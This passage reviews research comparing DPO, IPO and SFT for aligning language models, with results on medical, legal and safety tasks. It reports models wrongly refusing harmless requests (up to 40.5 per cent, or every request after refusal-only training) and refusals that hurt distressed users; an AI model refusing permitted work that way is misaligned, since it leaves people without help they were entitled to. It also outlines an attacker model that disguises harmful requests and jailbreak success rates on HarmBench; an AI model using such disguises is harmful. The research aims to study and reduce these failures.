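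This criticism is fair, but DPO does no better. When each pair has a single label, DPO's target margin is infinite for both the typo and the dangerous recommendation, and the margins it reaches depend on how easily the network can tell the answers apart. Neither loss contains any information about harm. Repeating the dangerous pair many times in an IPO dataset would make the model fit that pair more closely, but it would not raise the target margin.

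Rho's alternative first trains a reward model to estimate how strong each preference is, then strengthens the DPO signal on close pairs and weakens it on clear ones. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat both DPO and IPO. It also beat β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, by about 5 per cent at standard sampling settings. However, Rho was testing his own method, and summaries are very different from advice. The method could be harmful in a model that gives advice, because if every rater rejects a dangerous answer, the pair counts as clear and has less influence on training. A bank or clinic that wants larger margins on dangerous answers would need someone competent to grade how serious each error is, and a loss function that uses those grades.

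### Which answers the raters saw

IPO rewards an answer for beating the others in its comparison set, so its results depend on how developers chose that set. For example, the set for the savings question might contain answer A, which first asks about the woman's circumstances, B, which explains the risk straight away, and C, which offers warm encouragement. If 55 per cent of raters prefer A to B, only 55 per cent prefer A to C because some dislike being asked questions, and 95 per cent prefer B to C, then A wins both of its comparisons.

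If the three answers appear equally often, A's average win rate is 53 per cent and B's is 63 per cent, counting a comparison with an identical answer as half a win, so IPO favours B. If C makes up only 5 per cent of the answers and A and B split the rest equally, A's win rate is about 53 per cent and B's is about 50 per cent, so IPO favours A. People's preferences between the answers are the same in both datasets, but B does better in the first because it beats C, a bad answer, more often than A does.

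*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. No sampling scheme chosen without regard to the preferences can guarantee that IPO ranks an answer first when it beats all the others. For some sets of preferences, changing the sampling can move the winning answer to any position except last. A scheme suited to a particular set of preferences can put the winning answer first, but finding that scheme requires some knowledge of the preferences.

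The ranking is safe under strong transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition, but the savings example does not. So although IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model, it is most dependable when preferences have a similar structure. DPO does no better in the savings example, because its ideal solution also ranks the answers by average win rate.

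Even when the ranking is safe, sampling affects how strongly the model favours the top answers. Chen and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, drawing more of the compared answers from the top of the ranking widens the gaps between good answers. This makes the model more decisive and its answers less varied, which may be a loss when a question has several good replies, such as how to begin a conversation about a dying parent.

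### Summing or averaging over tokens

Some training code averages log-probabilities over tokens, as Ettinger and colleagues did when training Olmo 3 with DPO. In IPO, this averaging makes the same value of τ mean something very different.

Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and τ = 0.1. If the code adds up the log-probabilities, a margin of 5 is reached if each token's log-probability rises by 0.0125 in the chosen answer and falls by 0.0125 in the rejected one. If the code averages them, those changes would have to be 2.5 per token. The log-probability of a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise by only 0.22, so nearly all of the margin would have to come from making the rejected answer extremely unlikely. A developer who averages would have to set τ to 20 to get the original target.

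*Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses averaging over tokens in DPO (with β = 5), on the grounds that a summed margin partly reflects differences in length instead of quality. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), averaging makes it harder for a model to gain from length alone but can weaken instruction-following, and summing is more common in production. Readers therefore can't interpret a value of τ unless the paper also states whether its code sums or averages.

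### DPO and IPO on general benchmarks

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, using about 63,000 preference pairs from a general chat dataset. Training started from either the base model, the base model after SFT, or Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. In the table, MT-Bench is a chat test that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 10, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

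| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then SFT | – | 43.7 | 26.8 | 60.9 |
| Base, then SFT and DPO | 6.75 | 44.8 | 30.6 | 59.9 |
| Base, then SFT and IPO | 6.18 | 41.4 | 31.3 | 59.9 |
| Base, then DPO | 4.92 | 51.2 | 36.0 | 63.1 |
| Base, then IPO | 3.11 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 62.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, then SFT | 7.47 | 49.5 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, then DPO | 7.51 | 68.2 | 33.6 | 61.6 |
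| Instruction-tuned, then IPO | 7.60 | 67.0 | 38.1 | 60.7 |

After SFT, DPO was better than IPO at chat and on truthfulness, and about equal to it on mathematics and exam knowledge. Without SFT, both methods were much worse at chat, especially IPO, which also fell far behind in mathematics. Yet both scored higher on TruthfulQA and MMLU without SFT than with it. These are multiple-choice tests, so a model can do well on them and still be poor at conversation.

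When training started from the instruction-tuned model, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO at chat and 4.5 points higher in mathematics. Both preference methods beat further SFT on TruthfulQA by more than 17 points. This gap is relevant to models that give advice, but its cause is unclear because the comparison has no score for the instruction-tuned model before further training. Preference training may have made the model more truthful, or the extra SFT may have made it less so.

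The study is weak evidence about which loss is better. Saeidi and colleagues used a setting of 0.1 for both methods and do not report whether their IPO code summed or averaged over tokens. The target was very large if the code averaged, but modest if it summed, and may then have been too small to turn a base model into a good conversationalist. They also found that all the preference methods reached their best chat scores with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, so the main runs probably used more data than was ideal.

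A fairer comparison tunes each method separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight methods, including DPO and IPO, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried at least six values of β and four learning rates in each setting. After tuning, no method clearly beat DPO, and some were worse. Results depended more on whether a loss compares the two answers with each other, as DPO and IPO both do, or scores each separately.

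Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT data used before preference training. With only 5 to 10 per cent of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples, most methods reached at least 95 per cent of the chat score they achieved with all of it, so the SFT stage, though valuable, can be fairly small.

IPO may still be easier to tune. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tested small models on an arithmetic puzzle, DPO needed a larger β to train steadily, while IPO's accuracy changed little across the values tried. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) applied IPO to customer service, a more practical setting. The general benchmarks don't involve people acting on what a model tells them, and they give an advisory service little reason to choose IPO over a well-tuned DPO.

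### Online IPO and training as a game

The methods described so far train on a fixed set of answer pairs. In online IPO, the current language model writes both answers in each pair, a separate preference model picks the better one, and training updates the language model with the IPO loss before it writes more.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that online IPO is equivalent to a game between two models. Both answer the same question, and each is scored on how often its answer is preferred, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Online IPO's best solution is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither model can score higher by changing only its own answers. On average, each update is the same as in self-play, where a model trains against a copy of itself.

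Online IPO does not rely on a fixed comparison set, because its equilibrium depends on how answers compare with the model's own. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, and the reference model is uniform, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Online DPO generally has a different solution. Calandriello and colleagues find that, with only two possible answers, the two methods agree only when raters are evenly split.

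Training may not reach an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of IPO in which the latest model supplies new answers and may also replace the reference model. If the updates are too aggressive, the model can cycle endlessly between answers when preferences are circular, or collapse onto very few answers when preferences are strongly transitive. DPO has similar problems. The variant IPO-MD draws its answers from a mixture of the current and reference models, so the data change more gradually.

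AdvGame, a safety method first posted in December 2025, builds on this idea. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two separate models together. An attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests to disguise which is which, and a defender learns to help with the harmless ones and answer the harmful ones with safe, related information. Another language model compares pairs of outputs and picks the winner of each pair.

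Paulus and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with the DPO loss and another with the IPO loss, and the results were close. On HarmBench, a test with disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 31.6 per cent of the time against the original model and 4.7 per cent against each trained version. IPO did slightly better on a second set of attacks and slightly worse on a third. The source of the training answers mattered far more. For both versions, the answers came from a running average of recent models. When they came from only the latest model, with the DPO loss, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose to 19.9 per cent.

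## What do pairs of answers teach that good examples alone do not?

The rejected answer in a preference pair can help a model distinguish answers that look alike. However, good examples still account for much of what the model learns. In many comparisons that favour DPO, the DPO model also received more training.

### What each method does to a wrong answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to output the advice that a healthy adult should take at most 4 grams of paracetamol a day. In this made-up example, the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the words before the number. After those words, it assigns 0.5 to "4" and 0.3 to "8". The correct sentence therefore has a probability of 0.05 and the dangerous one 0.03.

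SFT on the correct sentence makes all its tokens more likely. If the probability of the opening rises to 0.4 and that of "4" to 0.6, while that of "8" falls to 0.25, the correct sentence reaches a probability of 0.24 and the dangerous one 0.10. The model is now better at choosing the number, but it is also more than three times as likely as before to write the dangerous sentence, because both sentences share the opening that training made more likely.

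With DPO or IPO, the developer would pair the two sentences. Their openings are identical, so the opening's log-probability cancels out of the margin, and the training signal comes only from the number and the text after it.

The drawback of DPO and IPO is that a pair does not determine the probability of unrated answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows how this differs from SFT with an example in which the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In the only pair, answer 1 is preferred to answer 2. The SFT loss reaches zero only if the model always gives answer 1. The DPO loss is also zero if the model gives answer 1 only 20 per cent of the time, never gives answer 2, and gives answer 3, which nobody rated, 80 per cent of the time.

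Whether this freedom helps depends on what the unrated answers are like. Yin and colleagues argue that SFT is enough when people can verify the best answer, and that adding DPO helps when something better than the chosen answer may exist. They tested this on six code-writing models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. SFT alone did at least as well on correctness as SFT followed by DPO in all six. Among correct programs, adding DPO raised the share that ran faster than a standard solution in five of the six models. Writing code is very different from giving advice, but by analogy, SFT might be enough to teach a tax deadline, while pairs might help more with explaining a risk to a nervous customer.

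### Where rejected answers come from

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that shows why the source of the rejected answers matters. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two pools, DPO's best solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β)

where π_chosen and π_rejected are the probabilities of finding answer y in each pool. Answers that are equally common in both keep their relative standing, and DPO amplifies any difference between the pools.

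Suppose 60 per cent of the chosen answers to the savings question begin by asking about the woman's circumstances, compared with 30 per cent of the rejected ones. The odds of opening this way are 3.5 times as high among the chosen answers. If the answers differ in no other way, DPO with β = 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of asking by 3.5. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 276,000. The same happens with accidental differences, such as length or formatting.

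Some rejected answers come from experts. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used doctors' original replies as the rejected answers and more soothing rewrites as the chosen ones. Such a pair mostly teaches tone if the rewrite keeps the medical content, but if the rewrite drops a blunt warning, the model also learns to drop warnings.

Developers can generate the rejected answers with a weaker model, as the Olmo 3 team did, which takes little compute. These answers differ from a stronger model's in many ways at once, so training on the pairs moves the model towards the stronger model's habits in general, and developers have little control over which ones it learns.

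The model in training can also write the rejected answers, which then contain mistakes it makes. But Pan and colleagues prove that if the rejected answers are random drafts from the model and β is small, DPO is little more than SFT on the chosen answers. A model's probabilities add up to one, so raising or lowering the log-probability of its own random drafts has no effect on average. DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half early in training, so the downward pushes on the drafts nearly cancel. This leaves SFT plus a mild pull towards the reference model.

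The pushes cancel only if the drafts are random. If a pharmacist reads 20 drafts and rejects the most dangerous one, the pushes no longer cancel, and the model learns some of the pharmacist's judgement from the pair. An advisory service that pays experts to pick out bad answers therefore gets information that good examples do not contain.

Finally, developers can create pairs by inserting mistakes into good answers. This gives them precise control over the difference within a pair, but the model might never have made those mistakes itself. Yin and colleagues inserted security flaws into sound programs. DPO alone raised the rate of secure code by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, while SFT on the sound versions raised it by 13 to 17 points.

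Using realistic errors as the rejected answers does not guarantee that DPO will work either. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tested models that fill gaps in code, using wrong completions from frontier models as the rejected answers. SFT on the correct completions matched the best method that used both sides of each pair, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper's explanation is that the model must stop at the right place, but DPO can favour any text that differs from the rejected answer, including text that runs too long.

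### How much the quality of each answer matters

Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the preferred and rejected answers separately. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with SFT, and took about 42,000 questions from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model ranked five answers to each question. The table shows the average of three runs for each kind of training, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

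| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 |
| SFT on best answers | 35.8 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| DPO, best over the model's own drafts | 37.6 | 58.0 | 74.5 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| DPO, best over medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 76.7 |
| DPO, best over low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 76.9 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| DPO, high over worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
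| DPO, medium over worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 |

Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 chat score from 25.8 to 36.5, while changing the rejected answers changed the score by only 3 points. In a separate test, the researchers kept the chosen answers the same and swapped the rejected ones to widen the quality gap, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. They conclude that DPO learns mainly from the chosen answers.

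That conclusion is convincing for chat quality, where SFT on the best answers alone almost matched DPO. However, a reward model scored chat quality, and it may miss a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer. DPO with the worst answers as the rejected side scored 5 points higher than SFT on truthfulness and 3 points higher on following checkable instructions (IFEval). Rejected answers may therefore matter more for accuracy and instruction-following than for chat quality.

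Pan and colleagues also replaced some of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself. When these pairs made up 10 per cent of the data, the chat score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen answers were poor, the chat score rose by only about 2 points.

### A comparison on clinical tasks

The most direct test in medicine is by Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on four tasks, one of which produced two scores:

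- **Classification.** The model had to recognise a urinary tract infection from a written rule. GPT-4 wrote 800 cases and three physicians edited them. The training set had 300 cases and the test set 200.
- **Clinical reasoning.** The model answered medical licensing questions without seeing the multiple-choice options. There were 4,095 training questions and 410 test questions. At least two physicians graded each answer and agreed 97.2 per cent of the time, with a third settling disputes.
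- **Summaries.** The model condensed hospital discharge notes into two or three sentences, with 4,500 notes for training and 300 for testing. GPT-4 graded the summaries from 1 to 5.
- **Triage.** The model decided whether a doctor or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message, and whether the message was urgent. One physician labelled the messages, of which 1,300 were for training and 200 for testing.

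For classification and triage, the rejected answers were wrong labels. For the exam questions, they were wrong options picked at random. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones. The table gives F1 scores for classification and triage. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that were right.

| Measure | Llama 3: start | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral: start | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
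|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (correct) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage: doctor or assistant (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Adding DPO significantly improved reasoning, summaries and the choice between doctor and assistant in both models. It did not help with classification, where SFT had left little room for improvement, and it raised the urgency score only for Llama 3. Even the best model got 60 per cent of the exam questions wrong. The summary scores may favour the trained models, because GPT-4 both wrote the target summaries and graded the models' summaries.

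Savage and colleagues give two figures for Mistral's choice between doctor and assistant after SFT, 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the main text. The figure of 0.52 is almost certainly correct, because the abstract of the accepted manuscript reports that DPO added 0.14, which fits a rise from 0.52 to 0.66.

*Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), the team's earlier version of the study, breaks the triage results down further. Of the messages that needed a doctor, Llama 3 sent 34 per cent to one after SFT and 80 per cent after DPO. Mistral's share rose from 25 to 64 per cent.

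The breakdown for urgency is worrying because Llama 3 recognised 89 per cent of urgent messages before fine-tuning, 76 per cent after SFT and 63 per cent after DPO. A model that finds only 63 per cent of urgent messages can have an F1 score of at most 0.77 for finding them, but the reported score is 0.91. All six urgency scores fit the breakdown to within 0.01 if F1 measured how well the models identified *non-urgent* messages, and if these made up about 80 per cent of the test. Llama 3 would then have missed about 4 of 40 urgent messages at the start and about 15 after DPO, while its score improved. Mistral's score fell slightly after DPO, but the share of urgent messages it caught rose from 64 to 76 per cent. The headline scores therefore rank the results the wrong way round for readers mainly concerned with missed emergencies.

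The 2024 version also included a fifth task, diagnosing the cause of low blood sodium from laboratory values. Neither method helped significantly.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, while contrasting answers give a model deeper comprehension. This is conjecture, since none of their experiments examined how the models reached their answers. The explanation also fits the triage task badly, because with only two labels, "doctor" already means "not the assistant", and the rejected label adds no information. SFT barely changed the models on this task, raising the share of doctor messages they caught from 30 to 34 per cent in Llama 3 and from 20 to 25 per cent in Mistral. Longer or stronger training of any kind might have helped.

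### Computing costs

Savage and colleagues report that DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. On one A100 graphics processor, 1,000 training steps for classification took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 minutes with DPO. The same number of steps for summaries took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO.

DPO processes two answers for each question and also runs the frozen reference model on both. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, a DPO step takes about 2.7 times as much as an SFT step. Since DPO came after SFT in this study, the two stages together took roughly three to five times as much compute as SFT alone for the same number of steps.

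These sums are small for models of this size, and expert time will usually cost an advisory service more. Wrong exam options and wrong labels provide rejected answers for free, but a clinician has to read an open-ended answer before rejecting it.

### Extra training as a rival explanation

The clinical study compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO, so the DPO models had more training on the same questions. The researchers also picked the best of several versions twice for the DPO models but only once for the SFT models. However, they trained the SFT models until the error on held-out examples levelled off, so more SFT with the same settings would probably have added little. A proper control would train one copy of the SFT model with more SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the full pairs.

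Where researchers have run such a control, the results depend on the chosen answers. More SFT helped a great deal in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, who chose the best of five answers. For Olmo 3, more SFT on the chosen answers hurt performance on every test, while DPO with the same chosen answers helped. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were worse than those the model had already learned from. SFT would then train the model to imitate worse answers, whereas with DPO it could still learn from what made them better than the rejected ones.

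*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also used UltraFeedback, but its SFT results were poor. After SFT on the chosen answers alone, Mistral 7B won less than 2 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons, with or without a correction for length. DPO won 9 and 17 per cent on the same two measures. The paper gives a similar explanation: the dataset's chosen answers are good enough to win a comparison but not good enough to imitate. Developers who have only mediocre answers may therefore gain more from pairs than those who can pay for excellent ones.

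Adding DPO to SFT does not always help much, even though it gives the model extra training. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams turned stated values into SFT examples and preference pairs. On one team's own prompts, the model trained with both methods won 12 per cent of comparisons and the SFT model won 10 per cent, with most of the rest tied. The gap was larger for another team, whose model trained with both methods won 40 per cent of comparisons on other teams' prompts, against 22 per cent for the SFT model.

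### The same data for both methods

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same Ministral 8B model, one with SFT and the other with DPO. Both used the same 2,540 pairs, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but SFT used only the chosen answer from each pair.

Of these pairs, 1,600 covered general topics and 940 came from questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each legal question came with ten passages from a legal handbook. In half the set-ups, the researchers removed the passage containing the answer, so that the right response was to decline. Four language models wrote the answers and another labelled them.

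The purpose was to train a model to judge answers rather than give advice. Its score is the share of test pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the better answer. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 general pairs | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| 156 legal pairs | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

Extra training cannot explain this gap, but the test suits DPO unusually well, because DPO directly trains the ordering that the test measures. Better ordering may not produce better answers. In *MedLLM* (2026), DPO sharply widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers for a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters, but barely changed its accuracy.

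The SFT copy also had two disadvantages. Franzone and colleagues tuned the training settings for DPO and reused them for SFT. Their published SFT loss also covers the question and the ten legal passages, not just the answer. The passages are much longer than the answers, so SFT probably trained the model mostly to predict text it would never have to write.

Another weakness of the legal score is that length revealed the right choice in the original pairs. When the passages lacked the answer, the preferred refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104. When the passages contained it, the preferred answers averaged 94 tokens and the rejected refusals 11. The researchers had Ministral 8B rewrite refusals and rejected answers to make the lengths more similar in both the training and test data. Training on the original legal pairs raised accuracy on the rewritten ones by less than 3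 points, while training on rewritten pairs raised it by more than 22. Much of that gain may come from better data, but the model could also have learned to recognise rewritten text.

DPO's gains were uneven too. On general-test pairs where the passages lacked the answer, the model correctly preferred a refusal 78 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent. On pairs where one answer was more complete than the other, it still did no better than chance. Of the 940 legal training pairs, about three quarters were about whether to answer at all, and only 31 were about completeness.

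*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested how models answer when a supplied text contradicts what they have memorised. A model that gives tax advice can face this conflict when the rules change after its training. SFT on such conflicts improved use of the text by about 6 points. DPO gave the largest gains in every comparison, including gains of 47 to 60 points for a 3-billion-parameter model on the benchmark that its training pairs resembled.

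### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then trained copies of it with several preference methods. One was KTO, which does not need pairs because it learns from answers individually marked as good or bad.

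A larger Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of answers it rated at least as good as the reference when there was little randomness in the sampling. The familiar questions resembled the training data.

| Measure and test | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy: familiar questions | 76.1 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Factual accuracy: AlpacaEval | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
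| Factual accuracy: harder instructions | 75.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Conciseness: familiar questions | 66.3 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Conciseness: AlpacaEval | 53.4 | 31.7 | 37.8 |
| Conciseness: harder instructions | 56.5 | 31.1 | 44.0 |

The paper concludes that DPO and KTO keep their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar questions, but the evidence is mixed. DPO scored 7 points higher than SFT on the harder instructions, but both methods lost about 14 points from familiar questions to AlpacaEval. With more random sampling, DPO lost 10 points and SFT lost 13.5. The judge agreed with human raters on factual accuracy only 78 per cent of the time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

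KTO doesn't compare answers in pairs, yet it was at least as accurate as DPO on all three tests. The benefit to accuracy in this experiment may therefore have come from including bad answers, rather than from pairing them with good ones. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) supports this idea. It separates DPO's updates into those that make chosen answers more likely and those that make rejected answers less likely. The latter updates affected behaviour on unfamiliar questions late in training, and the paper suggests that they may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

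Janiak and colleagues found much larger differences in safety. On BeaverTails, a set of unfamiliar harmful requests, the SFT model gave harmful answers 58 per cent of the time and the DPO model 13 per cent. But the SFT model had trained only on ordinary instructions, while preference training also used about 10,800 safety examples. The comparison shows that adding safety data helped, but not how much SFT on the same safe answers would have achieved.

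DPO also did less well with a second model, Qwen2, which still gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of the BeaverTails requests. The paper's figure of 0.4 per cent for the SFT version of Qwen2 is probably a misprint, because another table reports a large fall in that model's safety score on the same test.

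## Does preference optimisation make advice safer without more needless refusals?

Preference optimisation can make advice safer without adding needless refusals, but the result depends on the model, the preference pairs and who judges the answers. In some experiments, DPO made a model safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. In others, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose or fell together.

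### Two measures of refusal

A model can give fewer harmful answers simply by refusing more requests, so a fall such as the one Janiak and colleagues measured doesn't show that the model has become a better adviser. Researchers therefore measure two refusal rates. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) calls them H, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and B, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A good model has a high H and a low B.

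The team showed how easily a model can score well on H alone by training five models with SFT only on refusals. After five training steps, Llama 3 8B refused 93 per cent of harmful requests and 27 per cent of harmless ones, and after ten steps it refused every request.

H counts refusals, so a lower H does not always mean more dangerous answers. Human reviewers examined 44 replies in which models had failed to refuse a harmful request properly. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the forbidden content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

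### When a refusal does harm

If the 62-year-old with the technology share hears only "I can't give financial advice", she may go ahead with her plan. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child may be holding an empty packet and need to know where to get urgent help. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which introduces a test of high-risk medical questions, reports that safety filters prevent some dangerous answers but often prevent safe and useful ones too.

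People in distress can also take a refusal personally. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used language models for mental health support said that refusals were based on wrong assumptions about their intentions and left them feeling insulted or watched. Some wanted the model to ask what they meant before it declined. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds more empathy in refusals about self-harm than in refusals on other subjects, but argues that they could still be more compassionate and less judgemental.

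Reducing refusals is not enough to make advice safer. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studied how eight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Suppressing the internal signals associated with refusal made the models refuse less often, but it also made them acknowledge the risk of suicide less often. A model can decline to describe a method of self-harm and still respond to the person's distress.

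In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) say a reply to a risky prompt should contain a clear but supportive refusal, a brief step to calm the situation, a referral to outside help, and a short supportive closing. They wrote 14 example replies and matched them to 8,019 risky prompts. Giving Qwen 3.5 27B detailed instructions raised the quality of its refusals from 72 to 92 out of 100, as scored by another language model. SFT on the 14 replies, with added reasoning, made the model refuse and refer people to help almost every time, but its answers became less relevant to what the person had written, as might be expected when thousands of different prompts share so few replies. They did not test DPO.

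### Does SFT teach how to refuse, and DPO when?

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, compared SFT and DPO in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 prompts from an English safety dataset, each with a better and a worse reply. Human editors corrected 3,000 of these examples to produce the gold data. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on the better replies, followed by DPO on the pairs.

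The test used 500 harmful requests, on subjects such as violence, crime and hate speech, and 200 harmless everyday instructions. It therefore covers general harmful requests more than advice. Google's Gemini judged the answers. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the language quality score is for the replies to harmful requests.

| Training | Harmful requests: judged safe | Harmless requests: refused | Harmless requests: helpfulness | Language quality |
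|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, gold data | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, gold data | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT, all data | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT, then DPO, all data | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

After SFT on the gold data, the model wrongly refused 40.5 per cent of the harmless requests. DPO cut this to 11 per cent, and the judge still classed every reply to a harmful request as safe, but the quality of the Hausa in those replies fell sharply. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns to refuse fluently from SFT and learns when to refuse from DPO. They attribute the poor Hausa to DPO's objective, which rewards the difference between two replies and doesn't directly reward fluency.

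The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion much better than the second. On every measure, the DPO models score almost the same as the untrained model, which Lemofouet and colleagues consider safe only because it can barely write Hausa. The sample answers are similar too. When the prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model with SFT on the gold data warned against it and mentioned the legal consequences. The untrained model and both DPO models wrote garbled text about the shop and did not refuse. The judge was told to count any harmless reply as safe, so a perfect safety score does not mean the DPO models refused anything.

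DPO also seems unlikely to have taught the model when to refuse, given the training data. All the prompts came from harm categories, so the pairs gave the model little chance to learn that answering an ordinary question is better than refusing it. DPO also normally preserves much of the reference model's behaviour, yet nearly everything learned in SFT disappeared, which is odd. A technical fault that dropped the SFT stage would produce this pattern, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

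The scores for harmless requests are also inconsistent. The judge could label each reply helpful, partly helpful or refused, and a partly helpful reply earned half a point. If only 11 per cent were refusals, the other 89 per cent would each earn at least half a point, giving a helpfulness score of at least 44.5, but the reported score is 25.5.

The gains from more SFT data are easier to believe. Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations reduced wrongful refusals from 40.5 to 24.5 per cent and improved the language of the answers. But both SFT models gave false answers in good Hausa to a question about dahu, a millet dish, and the judge marked these answers as helpful.

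### When both kinds of refusal rise or fall together

Zbib and colleagues used DPO data better suited to teaching a model when to refuse, because half of their 20,000 preference pairs had harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one was harmful. For harmless prompts, they tried ranking one helpful answer above another and, in a separate design, ranking a helpful answer above a refusal.

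They began with SFT on mixtures of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. For each model, they picked the version with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90 per cent, then applied DPO to it. The test used 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts on general subjects, so this is not a study of advice either. The table gives the results for the second design, with B before H in each cell.

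| Model | Start: B / H | After SFT: B / H | After SFT and DPO: B / H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

DPO made Llama refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and made the two Qwen models refuse fewer of both. ALLaM's result was worse overall, because it refused fewer harmful requests but almost as many harmless ones as before. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which training shifts probability from the chosen refusals to answers that nobody rated, but the team did not measure this.

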